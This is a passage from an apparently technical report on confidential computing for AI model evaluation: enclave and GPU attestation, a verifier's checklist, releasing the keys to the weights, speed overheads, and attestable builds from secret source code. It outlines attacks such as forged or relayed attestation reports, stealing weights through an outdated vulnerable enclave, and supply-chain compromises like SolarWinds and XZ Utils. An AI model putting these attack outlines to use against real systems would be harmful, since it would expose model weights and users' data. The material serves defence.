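Without the nonce, the host could save a good report, restart the machine with different software and show the contractor the old report. If the report did not cover the public key, the host could forward a genuine new report but substitute its own public key and read everything the contractor sent.

The attestation report shows that the measured software supplied those 64 bytes. Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* points out that the hardware doesn't guarantee that the software keeps the private key secret. That depends on how its programmers wrote it, which the contractor can learn only from the code.

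### Extending the enclave to a GPU

Large models need GPUs, and a confidential virtual machine treats an attached GPU as untrusted by default. Nvidia's H100 was in the first generation of commercial GPUs that could join the protected area. Nvidia has published few details of the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces it together from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip.

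In confidential mode, the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it hides its protected memory and most of its control registers from the host. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU, and both sides derive encryption keys from it. The virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts them in a buffer outside its protected memory, where the host can see only the encrypted data. The GPU then copies the weights from the buffer and decrypts them.

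The GPU also has its own factory-set secret and attestation. A verifier program in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and receives a signed report. The program follows the signature through a chain of five certificates, ending with its own stored copy of Nvidia's root certificate, and checks with Nvidia that it hasn't revoked any of them. It then compares the report's measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes. If they match, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state.

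Nvidia's GPU protection only works together with a confidential virtual machine, because the virtual machine holds the weights unencrypted before sending them to the GPU, has the keys to the connection, and fully controls the GPU's settings. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

The GPU's report is also insufficient without the processor's, because it shows only that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode somewhere. A dishonest host could obtain such a report and run the model on an ordinary GPU in the same server. The processor's report rules this out if the measured software refuses to use any GPU it has not checked. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places the GPU's evidence in the TDX report's small user-data field, presumably as a hash so that it fits, and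 one signature then covers both.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper on running models in enclaves, also describes a simpler arrangement in which the weights would stay encrypted until they reached an accelerator that could do its own attestation and decryption. The main processor would only pass encrypted data along, so it would not need an enclave. Current Nvidia systems need enclaves on both the main processor and the accelerator.

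According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, while the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. The unencrypted memory is a limited risk because it sits inside the GPU's package, where it is hard to probe without destroying the chip. The unencrypted links are a bigger problem in the running case, because the model's 140 gigabytes of weights do not fit in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. At least two H100s would have to exchange data, and they would have to send it through the host processor to keep it encrypted. A single Blackwell B200 could hold all the weights, since it has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

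### The verifier's checklist

Before sending any secrets, each party should check the following, in this order:

| Check | What the verifier does | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature chain | Follows the signature from the report to the chip's certificate, then to a stored copy of the maker's root certificate | A fake report from a machine with no enclave |
| 2. Revocation and firmware version | Looks for the certificate on the maker's list of revoked ones and rejects firmware below a chosen version | A genuine chip with leaked keys or known security holes |
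| 3. Nonce | Confirms that the report includes the number it just sent | An old report from before the host changed the software |
| 4. Measurements | Compares every measured layer with its expected value | Altered firmware, operating system, settings or application |
| 5. Debug mode | Confirms that it is off | A genuine enclave that the host can look into |
| 6. GPU report | Checks the GPU's certificates and measurements, and that the processor's report covers them | An unprotected GPU, or a report from a GPU outside this session |
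| 7. Channel key | Hashes the public key it received and compares the result with the report | A host that intercepts the connection |

The verifier checks the signature first because, until then, anyone could have written the rest of the report. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of the maker's root certificate, since an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded copy with a fake.

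A valid signature shows only that the report came from a genuine chip. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) notes that Intel provides the means to check the signature but expects customers to judge the contents, including which firmware is too old. In TDX, the processor hardware and several pieces of Intel software each have a security version number. The newest AMD reports also list which security fixes were active when the enclave started and which are active now, so a verifier can check for a particular fix.

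The contractor can rely on the GPU report only if it has also checked the measurements of the software in the virtual machine. It has no direct connection to the GPU, so it relies on that software to confirm that the report came from the GPU it is using.

The contractor normally runs these checks after the enclave has started. AMD's Identity Block allows a check before startup. The enclave's owner signs the expected measurement in advance, and the Secure Processor refuses to start the enclave if the actual measurement differs.

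None of these checks shows where the machine is, yet the protection assumes that nobody is tampering with the hardware (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, *Proof of Cloud*, 2025). A host could pass the contractor's request to a genuine machine in a private workshop, where somebody has attached a device to the memory, and every check would still pass. *Proof of Cloud* proposes combining the enclave's report with one from the server's TPM to show that both come from the same machine in a known data centre. *PRA-TLS* (2026) detects relayed reports by using two protected programs, each of which derives a key that depends on the machine it is running on. One encrypts the nonce and the other tries to decrypt it, which fails if they are on different machines.

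### Releasing the keys to the weights

Once an enclave has passed the checks, the developer can let it decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend encrypting the weights beforehand. The developer can then keep the 140-gigabyte file in ordinary cloud storage. The enclave's software should contain no secrets, because its image (the file from which the enclave starts) is not encrypted. This software can be a general-purpose loader that works with many models and rarely needs to change.

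The developer keeps the decryption key in a key management service, a system that uses keys on behalf of approved programs and logs each use. The release then takes four steps:

1. The enclave downloads the encrypted weights and opens a secure connection to the key service.
2. It sends its attestation report, which covers its temporary public key.
3. The key service goes through the checklist. If everything passes, it encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
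4. The enclave recovers the decryption key with its private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The contractor can release its dataset and tests in the same way. If the files are small, it can skip the key service, check the report itself, and then encrypt the files directly for the enclave.

Where the key service runs affects whom the developer has to trust. A service from the same cloud company is the most convenient option, and some of these services can check attestation automatically. But anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the access rules and decrypt the weights outside an enclave. The cloud company could do the same, so this option doesn't protect the weights from it.

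The developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine, but it then has to secure the service and check attestations correctly. A mistake in checking the signature could release the key to a malicious program. The third possibility is to run the key service inside the enclave, so the key never leaves protected memory. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this is effectively what RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights requires for models that need protection from the most capable attackers, including states. Such a service is difficult to build because an enclave loses its memory when it shuts down and may have no safe place to store the key.

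For a single job like the running case, a key service on the developer's own machine seems most sensible. The developer could also keep the service offline except when the enclave needs the weights, as the paper advises for high-risk models.

The developer needs to keep the list of approved measurements up to date. Suppose it fixes a security hole in its loader but forgets to remove the old version's measurement from the list. An attacker can start the old version on a genuine chip, receive the key, and steal the weights through the hole. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. Approving an enclave in debug mode would be just as dangerous, since the host could read the weights as soon as the enclave decrypted them.

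### Knowing what a measurement stands for

Comparing a measurement with its expected value helps only if the verifier knows what software that value represents. If the developer tells the contractor which value to expect, a match shows only that the enclave is running whatever the developer built, which could include code that saves the test questions.

The enclave runs a compiled program that may differ from the published source code, so the source alone doesn't show what is running. With a reproducible build, the contractor can compile the source itself, get an identical image and calculate the same measurement. Trask and colleagues add that the contractor can also leave this check to somebody it trusts, and that one honest person can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

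Trail of Bits, a security firm, found that hardly anyone rebuilds an enclave to check its measurement. Its engineer tried to rebuild an early version of the enclave that the messaging app Signal uses to find a user's contacts, but both sets of published instructions failed. MobileCoin, a payment system, provided a ready-made build environment, which checkers had to use to get the right measurement. Such environments are hundreds of megabytes and hard to audit, so checkers still largely had to trust MobileCoin.

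When a reproducible build is not possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source. The parties could also use an outside organisation's enclave program that others have already verified. Both options are better than letting one side build the image alone, because that side could add a way to leak the other's secrets.

The computer that builds the image also needs protection, because an attacker who controls it can insert code that will run where the weights are unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk which showed that some enclave build tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with access to the network could have added malware to them. They recommend checking every build tool, starting from an empty image, and adding only the libraries that the program needs.

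Current systems do not fully meet these standards. Trask and colleagues tested a Google model on Google's cloud, using an operating system whose source code is public and whose build process outsiders have validated. But nobody outside Google can reproduce the individual builds, because they require Google's private signing keys.

### Two parties in one enclave

Chip makers designed enclaves to protect one customer from the host, but the same hardware can also protect two customers from each other, because the attestation report is equally useful to anyone who receives it. The developer can start the enclave, and the contractor can run the whole checklist without trusting the developer. Trask and colleagues explain that starting the enclave gives a party no power over it except to switch it off.

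The two parties also have to agree on exactly what the enclave will do. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) uses a manifest that lists the components and rules for the job. In the running example, the manifest could contain the hashes of the weights, training program, dataset and test set, and the rule for who receives the adapter and the score.

The enclave locks the manifest so that it can't be replaced, then signs it with a key it generated internally. The attestation report covers this key. Each party sends its own nonce, checks the report, and confirms that the signed manifest matches the agreement before releasing its secrets. If the developer tries to swap the training program, the contractor sees the wrong hash and withholds its dataset.

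The order in which the parties release their secrets doesn't matter much. If the developer sends its key first and the contractor backs out, the weights are in an enclave that can only run the agreed job. The host or the developer could shut the enclave down halfway through, but this would destroy the unencrypted data in its memory and reveal nothing, though the parties would lose the work done so far.

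This arrangement assumes that both parties can inspect all the code that handles their secrets. If the contractor wants to keep its test program secret as well as its questions, the developer can see the program's hash but cannot tell whether the program would copy the weights into the results.

### The trust that remains

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In the running case, it includes the processor, the GPU, their firmware and all the software in the virtual machine. The developer and contractor can inspect most of that software but not the firmware, which the chipmakers keep closed.

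Trask and colleagues argue that the processor's closed firmware is a limited risk. Every customer of that hardware gets the same firmware, and the signing key depends on the firmware version, so the host cannot secretly prepare a special version for one victim. This is a good argument against a dishonest host, but it doesn't cover a dishonest chip maker. The maker could issue a certificate for a key that the host holds, and the host could then sign a false report about any software it liked. The contractor must therefore assume that the maker and the host will not collude. It must also assume that the maker can protect the secrets in its chips, but researchers have already extracted enough of them from one generation of AMD processors to forge reports.

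Adding a GPU means trusting Nvidia as well. Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's control registers from the host. Confidential mode hid almost all of them, but 1,042 fields still returned values. There is no public documentation of what each one does, and Gu and colleagues called on Nvidia to explain why the fields need to be accessible.

Asad and colleagues point out that the design requires no trust in the host as the software's operator but does require trusting it not to attack the hardware physically, even though the same company usually controls both. Attestation also describes the software only at startup, so it would not reveal that somebody had later broken into the enclave through a bug in the agreed program.

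In Trask and colleagues' test, Google was both the developer and the host, and its services also signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluators therefore relied on Google for part of the evidence that Google could not see their questions. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google. In June 2026, Lugani and Narjala announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that users of Google's Confidential Space, the service used in the test, could have Intel's Trust Authority verify the enclave instead. For an enclave on an Intel processor, this adds no new party to trust, since anyone who relies on TDX already has to trust Intel.

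## What an enclave costs in speed

Chips in an enclave work on unencrypted data, so a job runs far faster there than under MPC. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between chips. Published slowdowns range from under 1 per cent to a factor of more than 40, depending on how often a job sends data between chips and how researchers measured the slowdown.

### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely slows calculation inside the GPU. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on a B300, an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. The chain took 7.04 seconds in confidential mode and 7.03 in ordinary mode.

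Moving data from the processor to the GPU is much slower in an enclave. On the B300, the rate fell from 55 gigabytes per second to 11. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 on a B200 and found that the current software uses only one processor core at a time to encrypt the data for each GPU. At 10 gigabytes per second, the running example's 140 gigabytes of weights would take at least 14 seconds to load. Standard loading software is slower still, and took 287 seconds to load a 63-gigabyte model in Yin and Wang's tests. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel. At these rates, the 140 gigabytes would take over ten minutes with the standard software and about 18 seconds with the improved version.

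An enclave hardly slows a job that loads its weights once, but it does slow a server that keeps switching between models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested an H100, from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, and found that with models moving in and out of memory, throughput was 45 to 70 per cent higher in ordinary mode than in confidential mode.

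The processor must also send commands to the GPU through an encrypted channel, which adds a fixed delay to each command. When a model is spread over several GPUs, encrypting the links between them slows it further. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the capacity of these links by 10 to 18 per cent and made small messages take about four times as long.

### One step of writing text

To generate one token, a language model may need the processor to send the GPU nearly 200 commands, called kernel submissions, each of which starts a small program on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that a single submission takes 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode. They built a simplified version of the step that generates one token, with 181 submissions, and ran it in two ways.

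| How the step runs | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate submissions | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 times |
| Recorded once, replayed with one command | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 times |

The recording, called a CUDA graph, removes most of the slowdown because the processor incurs the delay once per step instead of 181 times.

The extra 12 microseconds per submission add up to about 2,200 microseconds over 181 submissions, which is only part of the 3,714-microsecond gap in the first row. The full gap works out to roughly 20 microseconds per submission. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a floor, and they measured about 31 extra microseconds per submission with eight GPUs in one protected group. The 20 falls between these values, but the paper does not account for the difference separately.

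Real software usually falls between the two rows. The popular program vLLM records the step in pieces, leaving about 185 submissions. With a small model and eight requests at a time, it generated 1,772 tokens per second in ordinary mode and 1,179 in confidential mode.

Yin and Wang dispute that submitting commands is the main problem. In their tests, submitting them one by one slowed both modes equally. They traced almost all of a 26 per cent loss in vLLM to 1,138 small copies of data into the GPU, which took 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32. The two studies used different GPUs and models, so each explanation may be right for its own set-up. Either way, the remedy is to make fewer, larger transfers.

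### Paired tests on eight B200s

For their main results, Asad and Grunseid compared pairs of runs on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Both runs in a pair used the same disks, model files and GPUs, and differed only in the GPU's confidential mode and the protection around the virtual machine. They restarted the server between runs because a GPU can stay in a bad state after a test. One early run without a restart showed a 16 per cent loss on a workload that actually loses 2 per cent.

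| Workload | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-weight model, stock software | 1 | 34–39% less throughput |
| 72-billion-weight model, compressed, patched software | 1 | Under 1% less in the main test |
| 229-billion-weight model, patched software | 4 | 1.5% less |
| The same model and software | 8 | About 3% less |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit | 8 | 13% more time |
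| Training a 43-billion-weight model of a different design, 16-bit | 8 | 11% more time |
| Training the 41-billion-weight model, 8-bit | 8 | 24% more time |

The large loss in the first row comes from time the GPU spends idle. Serving software normally copies each finished token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for each copy to finish before the GPU can continue. The patch moves this wait to a separate thread so that the main program can carry on. Most serving software did not yet include this change, so a contractor who rents a confidential GPU and installs a standard package should expect to lose 30 to 40 per cent of throughput. A 39 per cent loss makes a job take 64 per cent longer.

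The low figures for several GPUs also depend on long answers. On eight GPUs, the loss was about 14 per cent with 256-token answers and about 1 per cent with 2,048-token answers. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while they process the question, and a long answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. Multiple-choice tests therefore lose more speed, because their answers are short. Running the model on a single GPU avoids the problem because there are no links between GPUs to encrypt.

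Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which also sells it, but their results are less favourable. On a B300 with standard software, most of the models they tested lost 13 to 27 per cent of their speed. Changing one setting recovered more than half of the loss on one model, and a patch like the one above recovered more. Most of these figures come from single runs because Yin and Wang had limited time on the machine.

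### Independent measurements on Hopper

No independent group appears to have published a comparable test on Blackwell, but several have tested Hopper GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference*, from ETH Zurich, reports a 4 to 8 per cent loss of throughput on the H100. *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré at Stanford, reports an average loss of 22 per cent for a model with three billion weights and 0.3 per cent for one with 32 billion. A larger model keeps the GPU busy for longer at each step, so the fixed delays take up a smaller share of the total time.

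Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), three engineers at Anonym, part of Mozilla, got worse results on the same type of GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* reports throughput gaps of 17.7 per cent for a model with seven billion weights and 21.1 per cent for one with 30 billion, calculated as a share of the slower speed. As a share of the ordinary speed, the measure most of the other studies use, the losses are 15 and 17.5 per cent. The larger model also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity.

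The largest slowdowns reported for Hopper GPUs in ordinary use come from *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between TU Dresden and two companies. Running an eight-billion-weight model in an enclave on an H200 increased the time per token by 74 per cent for single requests and by 35 per cent for batches of 64.

The independent results support the claim that a large model can run in an enclave with little loss of speed, but they do not confirm the figure of 1 to 3 per cent for Blackwell. A faster GPU finishes its computation sooner, but the delays in moving data to and from it stay much the same, so they take up a larger share of the total time. Yin and Wang found that the same workload lost about 10 per cent on a slower Blackwell GPU and 26 per cent on the B300. Good results on Hopper may therefore understate the loss on newer chips running unpatched software.

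### Reading the model's activations

An evaluator may want to record a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, as well as its answers. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, timed this in a trial of remote evaluation on eight H200s, using GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that runs recording activations took 33 to 38 per cent longer in confidential mode than in ordinary mode. It appears on the website of Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave platform.

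The recording tool copies activations with small pieces of Python code that run after each layer. A CUDA graph skips this code when it replays a step, so the tool has to switch graphs off and send every command separately. Pour Demain tested the effect of switching graphs off by doing so without loading the tool.

| Set-up | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs on, no recording | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
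| Graphs off, no recording | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Graphs off, recording activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Turning graphs off raised the overhead from 11 to 33 per cent, and the recording itself added only about five percentage points. These timings seem to come from a second, unnamed model, because the post separately lists GLM-5.1's overhead as 6.7 per cent with graphs on and 33.4 per cent while recording. The post gives no control result for GLM-5.1, but the pattern is similar.

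The table also shows that the enclave causes less of the slowdown than recording activations does. Recording made the model 3.5 times slower in ordinary mode, and the enclave multiplied that by about 1.4. An evaluator would gain the most speed from a tool that turns graphs off only for the layers being recorded, which McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest as future work.

### Training on several GPUs

When several GPUs train copies of a model together, they have to combine their updates after every batch of examples. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that encrypting these exchanges made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average. Training GPT-2-XL, the worst case, was 41.6 times slower. Each of its training steps involved 142 exchanges with 12 encryption or decryption operations each, or 1,704 operations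 in total. Grouping the updates into fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown to about three times.

These figures are far worse than the 10 to 13 per cent on Blackwell, mainly because Nvidia had not released the drivers needed to train on several confidential GPUs. Lee and colleagues had to imitate the encryption with their own programs, which used GPU time. Their imitation closely matched a real confidential H100 when training language models on one GPU, but they had no real encrypted links to compare it with. The Asad and Grunseid measurements are more relevant to a server with Blackwell's built-in link encryption.

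Neither study trained an adapter. *PipeLLM* (2024) included fine-tuning in its tests and kept the overhead below 19.6 per cent by predicting which data the GPU would need next and encrypting it in advance.

### The running example and larger jobs

Suppose training the adapter takes 24 hours on eight B200s without protection. With the 13 per cent slowdown measured for 16-bit training, it would take about 27 hours, and with the 24 per cent slowdown for 8-bit training, nearly 30. The actual slowdown may be smaller. Each B200 can hold all 140 gigabytes of weights, and if enough memory is left over for training, the GPUs would only have to exchange updates to the small adapter.

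The contractor's test could run on a single B200. If it takes an hour without an enclave, running it in one would add less than a minute with patched software, but could add about 38 minutes with stock software. Even the slower run would be far shorter than the five weeks estimated for a multiple-choice test under MPC. Recording activations in the enclave would bring the total to nearly five hours if the ratios in Pour Demain's table also held for this model and GPU, but about three and a half of those hours would be needed without an enclave too.

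These estimates exclude the time the protected machine takes to start and to pass attestation, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure. Biderman and colleagues found that attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each session, which is trivial for a job of this length.

How much confidential mode slows training across several machines is still unknown. Ordinary clusters let a network card read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this. Data must instead go from the first GPU to its machine's CPU, across the network to the second machine's CPU, and then to the second GPU. At both ends, the transfer between GPU and CPU uses the slow encrypted path. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the CPUs to become the main bottleneck. A new standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards join the protected area directly, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid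 used did not support it.

*Double Blind Evals* describes a next step, confidential clusters of many machines, which evaluators will need as models grow beyond a trillion weights. In the 2024 enclave pilots the paper cites, computing overhead was a smaller obstacle than the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

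## Building signed software from source code that stays secret

In the running example, the developer's training code is private. Suppose the contractor adds a patch, a set of changes that makes the code run faster on a new chip, and wants to keep the patch secret too. An enclave can compile the code and the patch into one program. But the people who install the program will want evidence that it came from the agreed code, which neither side will let them read.

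### What a code signature leaves out

Software companies normally sign the programs they release, and the customer's computer checks the signature before installing a program. The signature shows that somebody with the company's private key approved that exact file. It does not show which source code the file came from, because the company signs whatever its build server produces.

Attackers exploited this gap in 2020 at SolarWinds, which makes software for managing networks. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they broke into the company's build server and used a tool that swapped in a malicious source file during the build. The stored source code stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. Companies and government agencies installed the result as an ordinary update.

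The 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression package, exploited a different gap, between the public source repository and the archive that packagers compile. The attacker put a malicious file only in the archive, so anyone who reviewed the repository was reading different code from what the packagers built.

### Why reproducible builds are not enough

The usual remedy is a reproducible build, which lets anyone with the source repeat the compilation and expose a tampered build server. This works only if every step gives the same result each time. Compilers often record the time or the folder they ran in, and some tools process files in whatever order the disk lists them, so their output can vary. Debian, a large Linux distribution, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. Some steps are hard to repeat. For example, phone firmware may contain a signed component, and common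 signature methods need unpredictable random numbers to keep the private key safe.

Customers who cannot rebuild a program themselves can rely on others who have rebuilt it. Reproducible Builds' *Sharing certifications* describes a proposal for several Debian developers to upload signatures confirming that they reproduced a build. A company with secret source could ask two or three trusted firms to do the same. But each firm would need a full copy of the source, the compiler and, in the running example, the contractor's patch.

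A matching hash also doesn't show that the source stayed secret. *Attestable Build Chain* (Muto and Suzaki, 2026) points out that reproducible builds check whether the outputs match, but not what ran during the build. A build server could produce an identical program and also send the source to a competitor.

### How an attestable build works

Hugenroth and colleagues' alternative is to build the software once, in an enclave that records what went in and what came out. The process has seven steps:

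1. A build service starts a new enclave from a public image. The image contains the compilers and a small supervising program called the Enclave Client.
2. The Enclave Client starts a sandbox, a restricted area inside the enclave.
3. A program in the sandbox downloads a snapshot of the source, including the build instructions. It hashes the snapshot and sends the hash to the Enclave Client.
4. The sandbox runs the build instructions.
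5. The sandbox sends the Enclave Client the hash of the finished artifact.
6. The Enclave Client requests an attestation report that covers the image's measurement, the source hash and the artifact hash. This report serves as the build certificate.
7. The build service publishes the certificate in a public log and destroys the enclave.

The sandbox is necessary because attestation describes only the software present at startup, and a build runs a lot of other code, including scripts that can execute any command. Without a sandbox, a malicious script could compile a backdoored program and then replace the recorded source hash with the hash of a clean version. The Enclave Client prevents this by accepting the source hash only once, before any downloaded code runs. The artifact hash needs less protection because users compare it with the file they receive and would notice a false one.

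The public log is a list that its operator can add to but cannot secretly edit. The log software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, a structure called a Merkle tree. To show that a log of a million entries contains a particular certificate, the operator needs only about 20 hashes. Similar proofs show that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Independent witnesses compare the final hashes, so the operator cannot show different logs to different people. If somebody later finds a flaw in the hardware or a compiler, users can also check the log for revocation notices.

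### What the researchers tested

The threat model covers attackers on the network, dishonest employees of the build service or cloud company, and people with physical access to the machines. It assumes that the enclave hardware works and that enough of the log's witnesses are honest. The system does not detect a backdoor in the source, but the certificate would identify that source, which would help people find the affected programs afterwards.

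Hugenroth and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which were easy to program. They concede that Nitro offers slightly weaker protection than SEV-SNP or TDX, because its trusted parts sit outside the main processor. They then used the prototype on software that is difficult to build, including the Linux kernel, the large compiler LLVM Clang and five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible. None of it required changes to the source code.

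| Build | Sandbox on an ordinary machine | Enclave with standard sandbox | Enclave with hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven projects | 82 min | 94 min | 134 min |
| Clang alone | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| NeoVim, a text editor | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |

Starting the enclave added about 42 seconds, which a build service can avoid by starting some enclaves in advance. NeoVim compiled faster in the enclave with the standard sandbox, probably because the enclave keeps all its files in memory. The hardened sandbox intercepts every request the build makes to the operating system. In the running example, the developer and the contractor would each run code they could not read, so they should use the hardened version and expect the build to take roughly 60 per cent longer, rather than 14 per cent.

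The researchers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for sequences of events that break a stated rule. They modelled attacks that altered the source, the build files or the enclave image, and one that passed off a fake repository as the real one. In every case, Tamarin found a successful attack when the model left out the relevant check and none when the model included it. The proofs hold only if the hardware and the log are trustworthy, and they do not rule out bugs in the prototype's code or in the sandbox.

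### Adding secrecy

The design published by Hugenroth and colleagues assumes that the source code is not confidential and does not keep it secret, though they note that enclaves could add this protection. In their prototype, the source is stored on GitHub, and software outside the enclave passes a temporary access token into it. A dishonest host could use the token to download the source.

*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a safer way to deliver the source code. Kettle is an open-source build system from Confidential.ai that runs in SEV-SNP or TDX. The person requesting the build first sends a nonce, which the host must enter in a field that the processor records at launch. The attestation report then shows that the enclave was started for this request. Once the other attestation checks pass, the requester sends the source over an encrypted connection. After the build, the enclave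 produces another report covering the record of inputs and outputs.

Kettle does not yet have a sandbox inside the enclave, so the program that writes the build record shares a virtual machine with the project's build scripts. A script that took over the machine could change the record and request a valid hardware signature on the false version. If two parties distrust each other, the builder would need to combine Kettle's delivery method with Hugenroth and colleagues' sandbox.

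The build must also run without a network connection, because a line in the patch could otherwise send the developer's source to the contractor. Each side therefore has to supply every library in advance. Arko and Asad write that Kettle cuts off the network after loading the inputs, but they list enforcement of a cut-off by the operating system's kernel as not yet built. A developer with valuable source should test the cut-off before relying on it.

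Imamura (2026) notes in *Attestable Audit* that a published hash hides a file only if nobody can guess the contents. A patch that changes a single setting might have only a few thousand plausible versions, so someone could hash each one and look for a match. Each side should therefore publish a commitment instead of a plain hash, because a commitment includes a secret random number that prevents this guessing.

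Keeping the source secret also means that more kinds of attack on the enclave matter. Some known attacks let an intruder read an enclave's memory but not change it. Hugenroth and colleagues could reasonably set these attacks aside because they do not affect a certificate for public source, but the same attacks would expose secret source.

### A build with two secrets

The developer and the contractor could carry out the build in the running example as follows:

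1. The developer publishes a commitment to its source, and the contractor publishes one to its patch.
2. Both read and approve the build script. It applies the patch, runs a particular version of the compiler with fixed settings, and specifies who receives each output. The script contains no secrets.
3. Both check the attestation of a new enclave running the public builder image, and confirm that it has loaded the approved script.
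4. Each sends its files and its random number to the enclave over a separate encrypted connection.
5. The Enclave Client recomputes both commitments and stops if either one differs.
6. The Enclave Client records the hashes and then runs the build in the sandbox, with the network off.
7. The Enclave Client hashes the finished program, writes the manifest, and requests an attestation report that covers the manifest's hash.
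8. The enclave sends the encrypted program to the developer and the manifest to both parties, then shuts down.

| Entry in the manifest | Who can match it to a file |
|---|---|
| Commitment to the source | The developer, and anyone to whom it gives the source and random number |
| Commitment to the patch | The contractor, and anyone to whom it gives the patch and random number |
| Hash of the build script | Anyone, if the parties publish the script |
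| Hashes of the compiler and libraries | Anyone who has copies of them |
| Hash of the finished program | Anyone who receives the program |

A build can be unsafe to run unsupervised even after its build script is approved, because large projects contain their own scripts, which run during compilation and are part of the secret source. The Enclave Client therefore has to treat everything in the sandbox, including the developer's code, as potentially hostile.

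The contractor also has to write a patch for code it cannot see. The developer can make this possible by sharing the interface, which describes the functions the new code must provide and the data they will receive. The contractor can then write its part as a separate module and test it against a dummy version of the rest. If the build fails, the error messages can expose the secret code, because compilers usually quote the line that caused the error. The parties could agree that the contractor will see only messages about its own files, with any quoted text removed.

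The finished program also reveals something about both secrets. The developer receives it and can study the contractor's module with a decompiler, which turns machine instructions back into rough source code. Removing function names and comments makes this harder but does not prevent it. If the contractor's method must stay secret even in compiled form, the program would have to run only in enclaves, and the developer could not have an ordinary copy.

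### Who signs and what a user can check

Arko and Asad treat the attestation report as the signature on the build record. The processor holds the signing key, so the build service has no separate key to steal.

The developer would still need an ordinary code signature, because customers' computers check for one. It can keep its release key on its own machines and sign the program after checking the manifest. Somebody who stole the release key could sign a malicious program, but could not get a build certificate linking it to the approved source. If the contractor also wants to prevent the developer from releasing a version built without the contractor's consent, both can sign the manifest, and users can reject any program whose manifest lacks one of the signatures.

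Somebody who receives the program later can make these checks without seeing any source:

- The report passes the usual checks of signature and firmware, and its measurement matches the public builder image.
- The manifest's hash matches the one in the report.
- The program's hash matches the one in the manifest.
- The log contains the certificate and no notice revoking it.

If the checks pass, the user knows that the program was built from the committed source and patch with the listed compiler and script. The checks do not cover libraries that the user's computer loads when the program runs. Imamura points out that somebody can replace these libraries without changing the program's hash.

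A certificate may also stop being valid. If the chip maker revokes a firmware version because of a security flaw, Imamura's design requires the developer to repeat the build on a repaired machine. The new certificate will cover the same program if the build is reproducible; otherwise the new program will have a different hash, and everyone will have to install it. A developer therefore has a reason to make its build reproducible even if no outsider will repeat it.

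Imamura also recommends a neutral host for the enclave. Researchers have extracted signing keys from current platforms with physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment. A developer that hosted its own build could do the same and forge the certificate. A cloud company with no stake in the result would be a better host.

### A reviewer who has read the source

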